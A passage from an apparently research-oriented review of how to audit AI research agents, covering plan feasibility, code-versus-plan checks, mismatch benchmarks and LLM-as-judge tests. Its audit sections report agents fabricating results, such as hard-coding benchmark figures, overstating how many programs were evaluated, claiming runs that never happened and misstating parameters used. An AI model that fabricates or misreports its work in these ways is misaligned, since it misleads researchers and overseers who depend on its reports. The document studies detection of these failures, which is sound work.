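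The study also shows what people miss when they only read a plan. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) had reviewers score the same ideas from written proposals. For expected effectiveness, the machine-written ideas averaged 6.0 out of 10 and the human ones 4.8. Once the experiments were finished, new reviewers gave them 4.1 and 4.8. Much of the drop for machine-written ideas probably reflects disappointing results, which reviewers couldn't have known from a proposal. But the later reviewers also noticed missing baselines (the existing methods that a new one has to beat) and heavy computing demands, which reviewers could in principle have spotted in the proposals.

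Paying a person to attempt each idea cost about $2,660 at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, excluding computing costs, while a review of a written proposal cost $25. Plans like AutoDiscovery's are much smaller, so an analyst could probably try one in an hour or two. An audit could therefore have annotators read every sampled plan and an analyst attempt a random subset.

### Scoring plans without running them

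Because attempts take so many resources, several groups have tried to judge plans from the text alone. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOPE, a benchmark based on 300 machine-learning papers. A language model receives a paper's research question, related work, proposed method and any constraints, such as limited memory, and has to design the experiments. A second model, GPT-5.2, compares the design with the paper's own and awards up to five points for each of six parts.

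The seven models tested averaged 14.81 out of 30, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest with 18.62. The models were better at deciding which experiments to run than at choosing datasets, baselines and metrics. Claude, for example, averaged 4.62 for its supplementary analyses but only 2.01 for its datasets. The changes that Si and colleagues recorded show the same pattern. Web search did not generally help, and GPT-5.2 did worse with it. Newer models have since replaced all seven.

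A plan can score low on this benchmark and still be runnable. A model that chooses suitable datasets but misses the paper's main ones gets only one point out of five for that part, even if all its choices are available. The benchmark's "redline" rule is closer to a feasibility check. A part of the plan gets zero if it relies on an invented dataset or baseline, uses a metric that does not fit the task, or breaks a stated constraint. Without web search, the share of plans that broke the rule ranged from 1 percent for GPT-5.2 to about 13 percent for Kimi-K2. When Liu and colleagues made models choose their datasets and baselines in a separate stage and record a reason for each choice, the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 14 percent to under 3 percent.

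The human validation of these scores is limited. One expert scored the plans for 60 of the tasks, and nobody ran the plans. The expert's agreement with GPT-5.2 ranged from 0.73 to 0.80 on weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. But Liu and colleagues had adjusted the rubric until the model's scores agreed well enough with the expert's, so agreement on new plans would probably be lower.

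Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026), in *Experiments or Outcomes?*, studied a different kind of feasibility. They call a claim feasible if it fits established knowledge and could be supported or refuted by experiments, whether or not any particular dataset is available. Five models labelled materials science claims as feasible or infeasible, given either the claim alone or the claim with descriptions of the source paper's experiments, the outcomes of those experiments, or both.

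Given only the claim, the models were right 60 to 68 percent of the time. When they also saw the experiment descriptions, GPT-5.1 improved by two points and the other four models lost between 5 and 14 points. Adding outcomes changed accuracy less, leaving every model between 64 and 66 percent. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that outcomes help more reliably than descriptions, but the evidence that outcomes help at all is weak. On Matthews correlation, which gives no credit for favouring one label, all five models did slightly or moderately worse with outcomes than with the claim alone.

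Their second dataset contains only claims that the literature supports, so the right answer is always "feasible". On this dataset, the descriptions improved the accuracy of the four models that had lost accuracy on materials science, and GPT-4o rose from 79 to 98 percent. The most likely explanation is that reading about an experiment made these models answer "feasible" more often, whether or not the claim was true. Mohammadi and colleagues also found that the models rarely checked whether the evidence tested the hypothesis at all. A language model that screens plans for an audit could have the same weakness and might approve a plan that confidently describes an irrelevant experiment.

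Better writing can raise a plan's score in a similar way. In Zhang (2026), *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, a small language model wrote research ideas, expanded them and scored them, partly on whether they named their data, baseline, metric and resources. None of the raw ideas counted as strong, but after expansion each run of the system produced more than 20 strong ones. An annotator needs those details to apply the six checks, but the details may be wrong, and Zhang stresses that the scores do not replace expert review or execution.

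Sengupta and colleagues instead had professors with 5 to 20 years of experience assess 25 of their agent's hypotheses about what makes online arguments persuasive. The professors rated 88 percent as moderately or strongly novel and 70 percent as worth pursuing, and compared the rigour of most of the experiments to that of a senior graduate student's work. This is encouraging, but the agent keeps only hypotheses that pass its own significance tests. If the 25 came from that pool, plans that could not be run had already been excluded, so the ratings can't be used to estimate how common such plans are.

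### Two labels instead of one

A No to "Is the experiment valid?" does not show what is wrong with the plan, so it is better to ask two questions. Can someone carry out the plan as written with the available data, computing power and time? If someone did, would either result bear on the hypothesis? Annotators can answer the second question even when the answer to the first is No, because it assumes the plan was carried out.

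| Plan for the hypothesis about savings and weight | Feasible? | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Regress body mass index on spending down and income | Yes | Yes |
| Regress body mass index on spending down, income and years of schooling | No | Yes |
| Correlate income with saving behaviour | Yes | No |
| Correlate income with calorie intake | No | No |

The survey has no column for schooling, so the second plan needs more data or one variable fewer. The third needs a new design.

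Two labels also make agreement between annotators easier to interpret. Suppose a plan uses a regression to show that spending down savings causes weight gain. With a single label, one annotator might mark the plan valid because the regression will run, while another marks it invalid because the survey cannot establish cause. They appear to disagree, but they might give identical answers if asked the two questions separately. Two annotators can also both answer No for different reasons, which the audit counts as agreement.

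The 2024 study by Si and colleagues provides a precedent. Its review form asked for separate scores for feasibility and expected effectiveness, each with a written reason. Expected effectiveness is not quite the same as informativeness, since an experiment can be very informative when the method fails. But the separate scores let the researchers see that reviewers found the machine-written ideas more novel and perhaps slightly less feasible, which an overall score would have hidden.

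If a subgroup has no members, the comparison is infeasible. If it has ten, the program will run, so the plan is feasible but uninformative. When a plan works only after a change, the annotator should label the original, note the change and then label the new version. As written, the proposal with the native speakers would get No for feasible and Yes for informative, at least on the researcher's budget. If a language model is the judge instead, the plan becomes feasible, and the annotator has to decide again whether the result would be informative.

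## Whether the code follows the plan: audits that read and rerun it

A good plan is of little use if the program tests something else. AutoDiscovery's annotators found that about 2 percent of programs departed from their plans. Most audits that compare an agent's code and output files with its plan or finished paper have found mismatches far more often, although they count different things.

### How to check a program against its plan

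An auditor can start by splitting the plan into commitments small enough to check against particular lines of code. Suppose the plan for the savings study is to regress body mass index on spending down and income for all 2,000 respondents, and to test at the 5 percent level whether b₁, the coefficient on spending down, differs from zero.

| Commitment | In the savings plan | Where to look in the code |
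|---|---|---|
| Data | The survey file | The file that the program loads, and any column it creates |
| Sample | All 2,000 adults | Filters and dropped rows |
| Variables | spent_down is 1 only for people who withdrew more than they saved | The line that converts the saving column |
| Model | Linear regression with an income term | The regression formula |
| Baseline | Everyone who did not spend down | The group that gets the value 0 |
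| Metric | b₁, in points of body mass index | The quantity that the program prints |
| Test | One test at the 5 percent level | The p-value, and the number of tests behind it |

The sample is easy to get wrong because many statistics packages drop rows with missing values by default. If 300 of 2,000 respondents did not state their income, a regression that includes income uses only 1,700 of them, even though the code contains no filter.

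The auditor also has to confirm that the saved code is the code that ran, since agents often rewrite their programs. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose saved source files matched one another but had nothing linking them to the runs that produced the results. In another case, reviewers recovered run records containing a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the source code, so they could match each result to its program.

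Reviewers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follow a checklist. They must compare every number in a paper's tables with the results file, look for signs in the logs that training took place, and check that the figures come from the actual results. They have read-only access, so they can't alter the evidence by accident.

Finally, the auditor reruns the program with the same data and random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), which should reproduce the reported result. The auditor then tries a new seed or a larger sample to check whether the result was due to chance. *Beyond the Text* (2026) automates a similar sequence, with a static stage that links a paper's claims to its code and a dynamic stage where an agent runs the code.

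Audits need to both read the code and rerun it, because each check catches errors the other misses. The savings program that omits income will produce the same 1.2-point gap on every rerun, and a larger survey would only make the wrong answer more precise. Reading the code won't show whether a faithful program's result arose by chance in a small sample.

### Bugs, deviations, omissions and fabricated results

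An audit should count different kinds of mismatch separately. A bug is a failed attempt to do what the plan says. In the savings study, the programmer might type the wrong category number and mark people whose savings did not change as having spent them down. A deviation replaces a planned step with another, such as using the logarithm of income. An omission leaves out a planned step, as with the missing income term. A result is fabricated if no computation connects it to the data, as when the program prints a gap of 1.2 points that someone typed in.

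These labels describe the program, not anyone's intentions. An omission often looks the same in the code whether it was an oversight or a shortcut. The labels are still useful because a bug needs a correction and a rerun, while a deviation may need only a sentence in the paper. Wang and colleagues do not count a documented change of design as a mismatch if the agent updates its description and conclusions to fit.

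Sometimes auditors cannot verify a claim from the files, perhaps because the agent deleted a log. Wang and colleagues label such claims "unverifiable". Without this category, auditors have to count them as passes or failures.

### Papers that passed review and failed on inspection

CodeScientist's evaluation allows a comparison between reading a paper and reading its code. The system attempted 50 ideas five times each and flagged 19 of them as discoveries because at least one run looked interesting. Jansen and colleagues sent the 19 machine-written papers to three outside researchers who had published in the same area. The reviewers rated soundness and novelty without seeing the code. The description of one passing grade for soundness began "Assuming faithful execution".

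Thirteen papers passed with at least two of the three reviewers. Jansen or a co-author then read the code and logs behind the discoveries and reran the experiments with more samples. This internal reviewer rejected seven of the 13, leaving six.

Three of the seven failed because the effect disappeared in the larger sample. Another compared its agent with a baseline that was too weak. One used a very simple benchmark that the system had made itself, with few samples and an unvalidated scoring method. One presented an agent that was partly hard-coded and partly a reinvention of a known statistical model.

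The last of the seven was the agent that did not use its own graph, a record of linked facts about a simulated world. The paper reported that agents did better if they verified the graph before using it, and two of the three outside reviewers rated the paper sound. But in the code, both the new agent and the baseline chose their actions at random, so verification cannot have helped.

Such faults are hard to find because most of the program does what the paper describes. CodeScientist's programs averaged about 500 lines, and Jansen and colleagues note that the fault may be in only one or a few of them. A smaller finding in the same paper did hold up. The language model confirmed only about 80 percent of the facts it had extracted for the graph when it rechecked them.

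Agreement among the three outside reviewers did little to predict which papers would survive. All three reviewers had rated eight of the 13 papers both sound and novel, and four of those eight survived, compared with two of the other five. The three papers whose effects disappeared on rerunning were all among those eight.

How the discoveries were selected probably contributed to the failed reruns. If a useless method has a 5 percent chance of looking good in one run, it has a 23 percent chance of doing so at least once in five completed runs (1 − 0.95⁵). CodeScientist partly guards against this by comparing the five runs for each idea and labeling the results consistent only if at least four reach the same conclusion. Since the system writes new code for each run, the comparison also tests whether the finding depends on one particular program.

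Only one person did the internal review, so there is no agreement figure for it. A second expert would almost certainly have agreed about the random actions, but might have accepted one of the weak baselines. The reviewer let some faults pass when they were unlikely to change a result, such as using training data to test a method that learns nothing from it. Jansen and colleagues warn that they may have missed other faults. Measuring how many faults an auditor misses requires programs with known mismatches, such as those collected in the SciCoQA dataset.

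### 117 papers with their code and logs

Zhang and colleagues built ResearchArena, a setup that lets general-purpose coding agents carry out entire studies with little guidance. They tested Codex (with GPT-5.4), Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Kimi Code (with K2.5). Newer models have since replaced all three models. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in total.

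An automatic reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.34 for rejected and 5.59 for accepted human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs. Average scores fell by 0.85 for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code.

This drop is weaker evidence for the value of reading code than it seems, because the reviewers changed along with the materials. Across the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89 and Kimi Code gave 5.69, a difference larger than the drop itself. A fairer test would have the same reviewer score each paper with and without the artifacts.

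The human inspection is more informative. Two of Zhang's team examined each paper together with its artifacts and looked for specific faults.

| Agent | Paper contradicts its artifacts | Experiments depart from the plan | Experiments too limited | Planned experiments per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 31% | 18% | 26% | 10.6 |
| Codex | 5% | 21% | 41% | 5.7 |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 33% | 82% | 13.2 |

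The second column counts papers whose numbers differ from the output files, or whose described settings or components differ from the code. Zhang and colleagues call all of these "fabricated results", which is too strong for some of them, since a single misreported setting is enough for a paper to be counted. Departures from the plan include a planned baseline that the agent never ran. The agents knew their computing and time budgets when they wrote their plans, and were instructed to record any step they had to skip.

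Some cases were clearly fabrication. For a paper on adapting image models to new conditions, Kimi Code hard-coded benchmark figures and generated each run's "results" by sampling around them. In another paper, Claude Code claimed to have evaluated 87 benchmark programs, but the artifacts supported only 20. A Kimi Code paper on processor scheduling had a more ordinary fault, a bug in the code that classified tasks.

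An audit should check separately whether a paper followed its plan and whether it matches its artifacts. Eight of Codex's 39 papers departed from their plans, but only two contradicted their artifacts, so at least six departed from the plan without being counted as misreported. Kimi Code had 30 papers that contradicted their artifacts and 13 that departed from their plans. Readers can use the results of an agent that changes its plan and reports what it did, but they can't use results that an agent invented.

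The two inspectors judged each paper together and gave it one label, so nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed independently. They also had the automatic reviews in front of them, which may have steered them towards some faults and away from others. Zhang and colleagues have released the papers, code, logs and inspection results, so two outsiders could label a sample separately and measure their agreement.

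*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a review of all the code that agents committed for two papers, along with the raw records of their calls to the language model. The reviewers found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agent had supplied a script to reproduce all the results. But two papers are too few to show that misreporting is rare. If 78 percent of such papers contained misreporting, an auditor who checked two would still find both clean about 5 percent of the time.

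### Real numbers in the wrong place

A reported number may appear in the agent's files and still be wrong for the sentence that contains it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in papers from Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 submissions had passed integrity checks by a language model, GPT-6 Astra.

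The judge rarely found open cheating. The agents' work failed only 1 percent of the criteria on hard-coded values, but it failed 52 percent of the criteria on whether the paper matched the code, often over details. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then had people label 256 numbers from 18 submissions. For each number, the annotators saw its context in the paper and the three closest matches in the result files, and they could open other files. They marked 45 numbers as settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 matched only a different quantity in the files, and six had no source.

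Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89 percent) came from the wrong source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues put the share at 81 percent after correcting for how they sampled the numbers. They conclude that agents misattribute real numbers more often than they invent them.

The percentage alone only weakly supports that conclusion. In a test that shifted reported numbers by seven units in the last decimal place, about 88 percent of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually have a match too, and annotators could have labelled it "wrong source". A share of 81 or 89 percent is roughly what one would expect even if the agents had made up all 53 numbers.

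The individual cases are better evidence. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but the files listed that value for the baseline. Other papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of one seed as an average over several. These look like copying errors from a crowded results folder. But in one case, the only match for a claimed "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 was a logged step time of 1.57 seconds, and that match is probably a coincidence.

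Two annotators independently labelled 48 of the numbers. They initially agreed on 41, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. The first annotator then revised four labels that broke the written rules, which raised agreement to 45 and kappa to 0.89. The second annotator had chosen the revised label in all four cases, so the changes were probably right, but the lower kappa better describes how consistently people apply the rules without a further check. Both annotators belonged to the research team.

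### A program that traces numbers to their source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program, without a language model, to do part of this work. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label the entry:

score = shared words / (√(words in either) × √(words around the number)).

Suppose a paper on the savings study reports a gap of 1.20, and the six words around the number are "people", "spent", "down", "savings", "BMI" and "gap". The matching entry has the label "regression, gap, BMI, spent, down". The two sets share four words and contain seven different words in total, so the score is 4 / (√7 × √6) = 0.62. The program requires at least 0.12. It also repeats the search with up to ten nearby values, such as 1.18 and 1.22, and certifies the number only if none of them scores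 as high.

The program certified 85 numbers in the labelled sample, and the annotators had traced 78 of them to the right source. It accepted 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers. Checking only whether a number occurs in the files was nearly useless, since that test accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers.

However, the method certified only about a quarter of all the numbers. Most of the rest were traceable, so an auditor should check a number that lacks a certificate rather than count it as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised about 95 percent of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. Both methods accepted 52 of the numbers held out for testing and were right about 51 of them. An audit could accept the numbers that pass both checks and have people examine the others.

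Even a correct certificate is weak evidence that the code follows the plan. The savings program could record its 1.2-point gap under a clear label, and the paper could copy it accurately, even though the code omits income.

### Claims that nobody can check

Wang and colleagues audited more of the research process, from the literature behind an idea to the conclusions in the final report. They built Xcientist, a research agent that keeps detailed records, and compared it with three other systems on three tasks. A language model extracted each system's main claims and labelled each one supported, drifted (contradicted by the evidence) or unverifiable.

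One part of the audit asked whether the design that a claim describes is the design that actually ran. Added up over the three tasks, the results were:

| System | Claims | Drifted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xcientist | 122 | 1 | 7 |
| EvoScientist | 33 | 0 | 24 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 38 | 0 | 33 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 43 | 2 | 29 |

Wang and colleagues combine the last two columns into a "claim drift rate". On these totals, the rate is 7 percent for Xcientist and 77 percent for the other three systems together. Confirmed mismatches make up 1 percent of Xcientist's claims and 2 percent of the others'. Nearly all of the difference comes from missing records. The comparison may favour Xcientist because the audit used links between ideas and experiments in Xcientist's files.

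Across the whole audit, including claims about literature and conclusions, 198 claims were unverifiable. A second language model with web access searched for more evidence and judged 135 of them supported and 35 drifted, leaving 28 unresolved. Counting all 198 as failures would have been wrong most of the time, though enough had drifted that passing them all would have hidden many real mismatches.

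People reviewed only 20 selected claims. They kept the automatic label for 14 and changed it for six, five of them because they had recovered missing records. The 70 percent of labels they kept is not an agreement rate, because the reviewers could find evidence that the model had not seen.

The human review did confirm one mismatch that a quick comparison of plan and code could easily miss. Xcientist claimed that one component of a neural network was essential because performance collapsed without it. The test skipped the component's training but left it in the network, where it still contributed untrained output. The collapse therefore did not show how the network would perform without the component.

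### Why AutoDiscovery's failure rate is so much lower

Differences between the audits, rather than more reliable code, probably account for much of the gap between AutoDiscovery's 2 percent and the figures in these other studies. A stronger model is an unlikely explanation, since AutoDiscovery used older models than ResearchArena.

The most basic difference is the size of the item. An AutoDiscovery program tests one hypothesis, usually on one table and within a ten-minute limit. ResearchArena's agents planned an average of 9.8 experiments per paper and spent 4 to 13 hours on each. If each experiment had an independent 2 percent chance of departing from its plan, 18 percent of papers would contain at least one departure (1 − 0.98⁹·⁸), and the inspectors found departures in 24 percent. Into the Unknown shows the same effect in real data. Its judge failed 20 percent of the integrity criteria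 but 84 percent of the submissions, because one failed criterion was enough to fail a paper.

How each study selected its items also matters. AutoDiscovery's annotators sampled from a whole run, including experiments with dull results. CodeScientist's reviewer examined only results that the system had flagged as interesting, where errors and lucky samples are more common. ResearchArena's inspectors examined every paper, so such selection can't explain the rates it reports.

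Definitions differ even more. CodeScientist's internal reviewer rejected 54 percent of the papers that had passed outside review, but the reasons included weak baselines and effects that failed to replicate, which can occur even when a program follows its plan exactly. Only the random-action paper, 1 of 13 (8 percent), was clearly unfaithful to its plan. With so few papers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 36 percent, which includes AutoDiscovery's rate.

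The result can also depend on which person or model applies the definition. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions with the same rubric, it passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed six. AutoDiscovery's annotators had no published rule for small deviations, so they may have accepted changes that ResearchArena's inspectors would have counted.

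The remaining difference is what the annotators saw. ResearchArena's inspectors and CodeScientist's internal reviewer worked with the code, but AutoDiscovery's annotators may not have. If they could detect only one fault in five from the materials they saw, an observed fault rate of 2 percent would mean a true rate of 10 percent.

An outside programmer could test this by reading the code for 30 randomly chosen AutoDiscovery experiments that the annotators marked as faithful. If the true rate were 10 percent, about 8 percent of the programs marked as faithful would still contain a fault, and a sample of 30 would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one.

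## Tests with known mismatches: how many errors auditors catch

An outside programmer would miss some faults too, and the audit would not show how many. Nobody knows in advance which of an agent's programs are faulty, so if every annotator overlooks a program's fault, that program is recorded as sound.

Two rates describe how well an auditor detects faults. Recall is the share of faulty items that the auditor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the auditor flags by mistake. If p is the true share of faulty items, then

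share flagged = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate.

An ordinary audit measures only how often annotators flag errors. If they flag 2 percent of programs, the true error rate may be much higher because they miss most faults, or it may be zero because every flag is a mistake. To find out which, someone has to give the annotators items with known faults, either documented by other people or planted for the test.

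### Documented mismatches between papers and code

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, assembled 635 mismatches between scientific papers and their code, 92 real and 543 synthetic. They count a mismatch only if it changes the scientific logic, the experimental protocol or the mathematics. They leave out ordinary bugs, default settings that a user can change to the paper's values, and routine engineering details. This definition is narrower than implementation faithfulness, which a bug can also violate.

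| Type | Meaning | Example from the savings study | Share of real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | The code does something other than what the paper describes | The program predicts obesity, yes or no, instead of body mass index | 55% |
| Paper omission | The code contains an important step that the paper leaves out | The program drops everyone over 70 without saying so | about 32% |
| Code omission | The paper describes a step that the code lacks | The program leaves out income | about 13% |

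In one real mismatch, the paper describes computing two numbers and using them to rescale and shift the output of a neural network layer. The code first squeezes both numbers into the range 0 to 1, so the rescaling can only shrink the output and the shift can only raise it.

The real cases come from two sources. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 10,636 user reports from 1,890 code repositories, had a small language model pick out 232 candidates, and kept 59 after reading them. They also took 171 reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a published paper, and kept 65 of the 132 mismatches that GPT-5 extracted. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked all 124 against the papers and code, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych settled the cases where the models disagreed. The 92 that remained are all mismatches that somebody had noticed and reported, so ones that are harder to notice are probably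 missing.

For the synthetic cases, GPT-5 altered the code of 204 repositories, half of them from computer science and half from fields such as physics and statistics. The edits add 2.4 lines and remove 3.1 on average, nearly always in a single file.

### What the models missed

Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave each paper and its code to 22 language models and asked them to list any discrepancies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini did best on the real cases, finding 43 of 92 (46.7 percent). Newer models have since replaced both.

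Paper omissions were the hardest type to find. To find a code omission, a model can take each step in the paper and search for it in the program. To find a paper omission, it has to go through the program, which contains hundreds of details that no paper would mention, and decide which one matters. Recall also fell as the paper and code got longer, and most models did worst on the most recent papers.

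The trouble with recent papers matters for audits of research agents because a model won't have seen an agent's new plan in training. Recall on such work may therefore be lower than the benchmark figures. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych withheld the paper and supplied only the code, the leading models still found about half as many real mismatches as before. They could use summaries in the repository and probably what they had learned about the paper in training.

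The synthetic cases were easier than the real ones. GPT-5 found 70.0 percent of them, but it had an advantage because it wrote them. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 56.4 percent, ten points more than on the real cases. Differences make up 78 percent of the synthetic set, so it has fewer omissions, which are harder to find. The 22 models rank almost identically on the two sets (a correlation of 0.94), so planted errors are a good way to compare auditors, but they overstate how many real errors an auditor would catch.

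The models also reported many mismatches that were not on the list. For 20 papers, the researchers checked 224 of these reports from three models and confirmed 94 percent of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86 percent from GPT-5 and 67 percent from GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model. The confirmed reports and the listed mismatches, excluding minor ones, came to 129 mismatches in the 20 papers. Each model had found between 41 and 56 percent of them. These percentages overstate how much the models catch, because the 129 do not include mismatches that all three models and the original reporters overlooked.

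### A detector that reads in both directions

In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attribute low recall partly to the direction of the search. A single model tends to take claims from the paper and look for them in the code, which is a poor way to find details the paper omits. Their system, Dude, also searches from code to paper, with one agent listing the notable steps in the code and another looking for them in the paper.

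Searching in both directions creates two kinds of false alarms. An agent may interpret a vague sentence too narrowly and report a mismatch when the code does something else that the sentence also allows. It may also report trivial details that no paper needs to mention. Dude handles vague sentences by having a paper agent and a code agent exchange clarifications for up to two rounds, and it filters out code details that have little to do with the paper's contribution.

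The published percentages for GPT-5.4 on the 92 real cases correspond to these counts:

| System | Known mismatches found | Invalid reports | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 54 | 5 | 59% | 92% |
| Several agents without the safeguards | 69 | 24 | 75% | 74% |
| Dude | 74 | 5 | 80% | 94% |

Precision here is the share of counted reports that are correct. Dude used only 7 percent more text than the single model. Its largest gain, averaged over four underlying models, was 28.5 points on paper omissions.

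Dude's recall would probably be somewhat lower than 80 percent on other material, because its design fits the benchmark: it sorts its search into the same six categories that Baumgärtner and Gurevych use to classify mismatches. The precision figure leaves out valid reports that are missing from the benchmark's list, and the developers used Gemini 3.1 to help decide which reports were invalid. But Dude also did well on 20 recent conference papers, where it reported 45 valid mismatches and 3 invalid ones, compared with 29 and 3 for the single model. Recall can't be calculated for those papers because nobody knows how many mismatches they contain.

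### Known faults in scientific code, results and data

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, November 2026) reports a series of preregistered studies, with hypotheses and analysis rules fixed before the models ran. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, audited work by a model from another company. In the studies of results and data, Dong compared GPT-5.6 Terra with fixed checks, which are ordinary programs that apply written rules.

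For scientific code, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs to solve research problems divided into steps, each with numerical tests written by scientists. A program counted as defective if it failed its tests. The auditor read each program eight times and saw the task and the code but not the tests.

For results, Dong took 74 correct programs and created a small report for each, with a log and a results file. A second copy of each report contained a fault. In 49 of these copies, the report, log and results file contradicted one another. In the other 25, all three contained the same wrong number, so a reader could notice the fault only by working out the answer from the code. The data study used 280 small tables, half of them with a planted fault such as mixed units or duplicated rows.

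| Material | Faulty items | Flagged by the model | Flagged by fixed checks | Sound items flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, described as a solution to the whole problem | 81 | 88% | not tested | 69% of 150 |
| The same code, described as one step | 81 | 73% | not tested | 36% of 150 |
| Reports that contradict their files | 49 | not measured separately | 49 | 12 of 74 |
| Reports that are wrong consistently | 25 | 23 | 0 | the same 12 of 74 |
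| Data tables | 140 | 65 | 92 | 4 of 140 |

The model's own rate on the contradictory reports is unknown because it had already read the output of the fixed checks.

The first two rows cover the same programs, and only the task description changed. Before the change, the auditor sometimes objected that correct code did not solve the whole problem, though that code was not required to. In a separate study of short general-purpose functions, the auditor flagged 30 percent of defective programs and 16 percent of correct ones. Adding one sentence that told it to look for what the visible tests do not cover raised those figures to 61 and 37 percent. Recall is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate and the auditor's instructions.

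The fixed checks and the model found different faults. A program that compares numbers between files will always detect a contradiction, but it will miss an error that every file repeats. The model found 18 cases of mixed units or swapped columns that the data checks had missed. In one, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for three atoms of very different sizes. But it found none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 with shuffled target values. Together, the model and the checks flagged 112 of the 140 faulty tables.

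Dong read all 12 apparent false alarms on reports labeled clean and found that eight identified real defects in how the reports had been built, such as a wrong unit label. For the scientific code benchmark, an expert audit that Dong cites found contradictory instructions and tests so strict that they reject correct solutions. Some of the 81 programs labeled defective may therefore be correct, and an auditor who rightly passed them would have a lower measured recall.

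An auditor may also flag a defective program for the wrong reason. In the study of general-purpose functions, Dong kept the written findings from one reading of the 110 defective programs. The auditor raised findings on nine of them but described the actual failure in only five to seven. Models judged whether a finding described the actual failure, and they also did all the other ratings in Dong's studies. One of the raters was the agent that ran the research.

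### Calculations that never ran

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) tested models on 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. Each model had to write a program, which the researchers ran, and they graded the program's output rather than a number in the model's text. For problems without a printed solution, independent models had to agree on the reference answer, and an expert then worked through each one.

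Ran and colleagues also looked for fabricated execution, in which a model reports the result of a program it never ran. They searched the responses for phrases claiming a completed run and found 26. Two automated annotators sorted these into fabricated and honest claims and agreed on 25. Two human experts then reviewed the ten responses that both annotators had marked as fabricated, replayed the code and confirmed all ten. Eight came from two versions of ClimateGPT, a specialised older model, two came from Qwen-3.6-27B, and none came from the largest models.

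The ten cases are a minimum because the search depended on wording and skipped the models' reasoning traces. The experts also reviewed only responses that the automated annotators had marked as fabricated, so they could have caught false alarms but not fabrications that both annotators missed.

Strong models misreported their work in a subtler way. One problem about smoke from a chimney specified a table of dispersion coefficients. GPT-5.5 stated that it had used that table, but its code contained different coefficients. The program ran and its description matched the instructions, so an annotator would have had to check the coefficients in the code to catch the mismatch.

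### When a language model can replace an annotator

A language model can read hundreds of programs overnight, so auditors would like to use one in place of some experts. They can use two statistical tests to help decide whether that substitution is justified.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) requires at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. For each annotator in turn, the test checks item by item whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators, and ties count for both. Because the model is cheaper, it can score slightly lower than the annotator and still win the comparison. It passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

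If faults in research code are rare, the basic version of this test can pass a useless model. Suppose three analysts correctly label 100 programs, two of which are faulty, and a model calls every program faithful. The model ties with each analyst on the 98 faithful programs and loses on the two faulty ones. With an allowance of ten percentage points, it passes against all three analysts despite finding neither fault. Calderon and colleagues offer a modification for unbalanced labels, which an audit would need.

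*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item. The test takes at least three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how much agreement changes. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. By default, the model passes if the data show that its labels increase disagreement by less than 10 percent. About 100 items are often enough.

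This test uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, so it penalizes the useless model more. In the example above, alpha would fall from 1 to about 0.5. But 13 percent of the resamples (0.98¹⁰⁰) would contain neither of the two faulty programs, and alpha is undefined when every label is the same, so the auditor would have to add more faulty programs.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35 percent), or 95 (47 percent) when each model could use the best of several prompts. Success depended mainly on the task, so a model that passes on one kind of label still has to be tested on another.

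Both tests measure agreement with people, and those people can all miss the same fault. A model that noticed the missing income term would lose points if three analysts had overlooked it. Before a model replaces an expert, the auditor should also measure the model's recall and false-alarm rate on items with known answers. The auditor should measure these separately for bugs, deviations, omissions and fabricated results, because an average can hide a complete failure on one kind of fault, such as the duplicated rows in Dong's tables.

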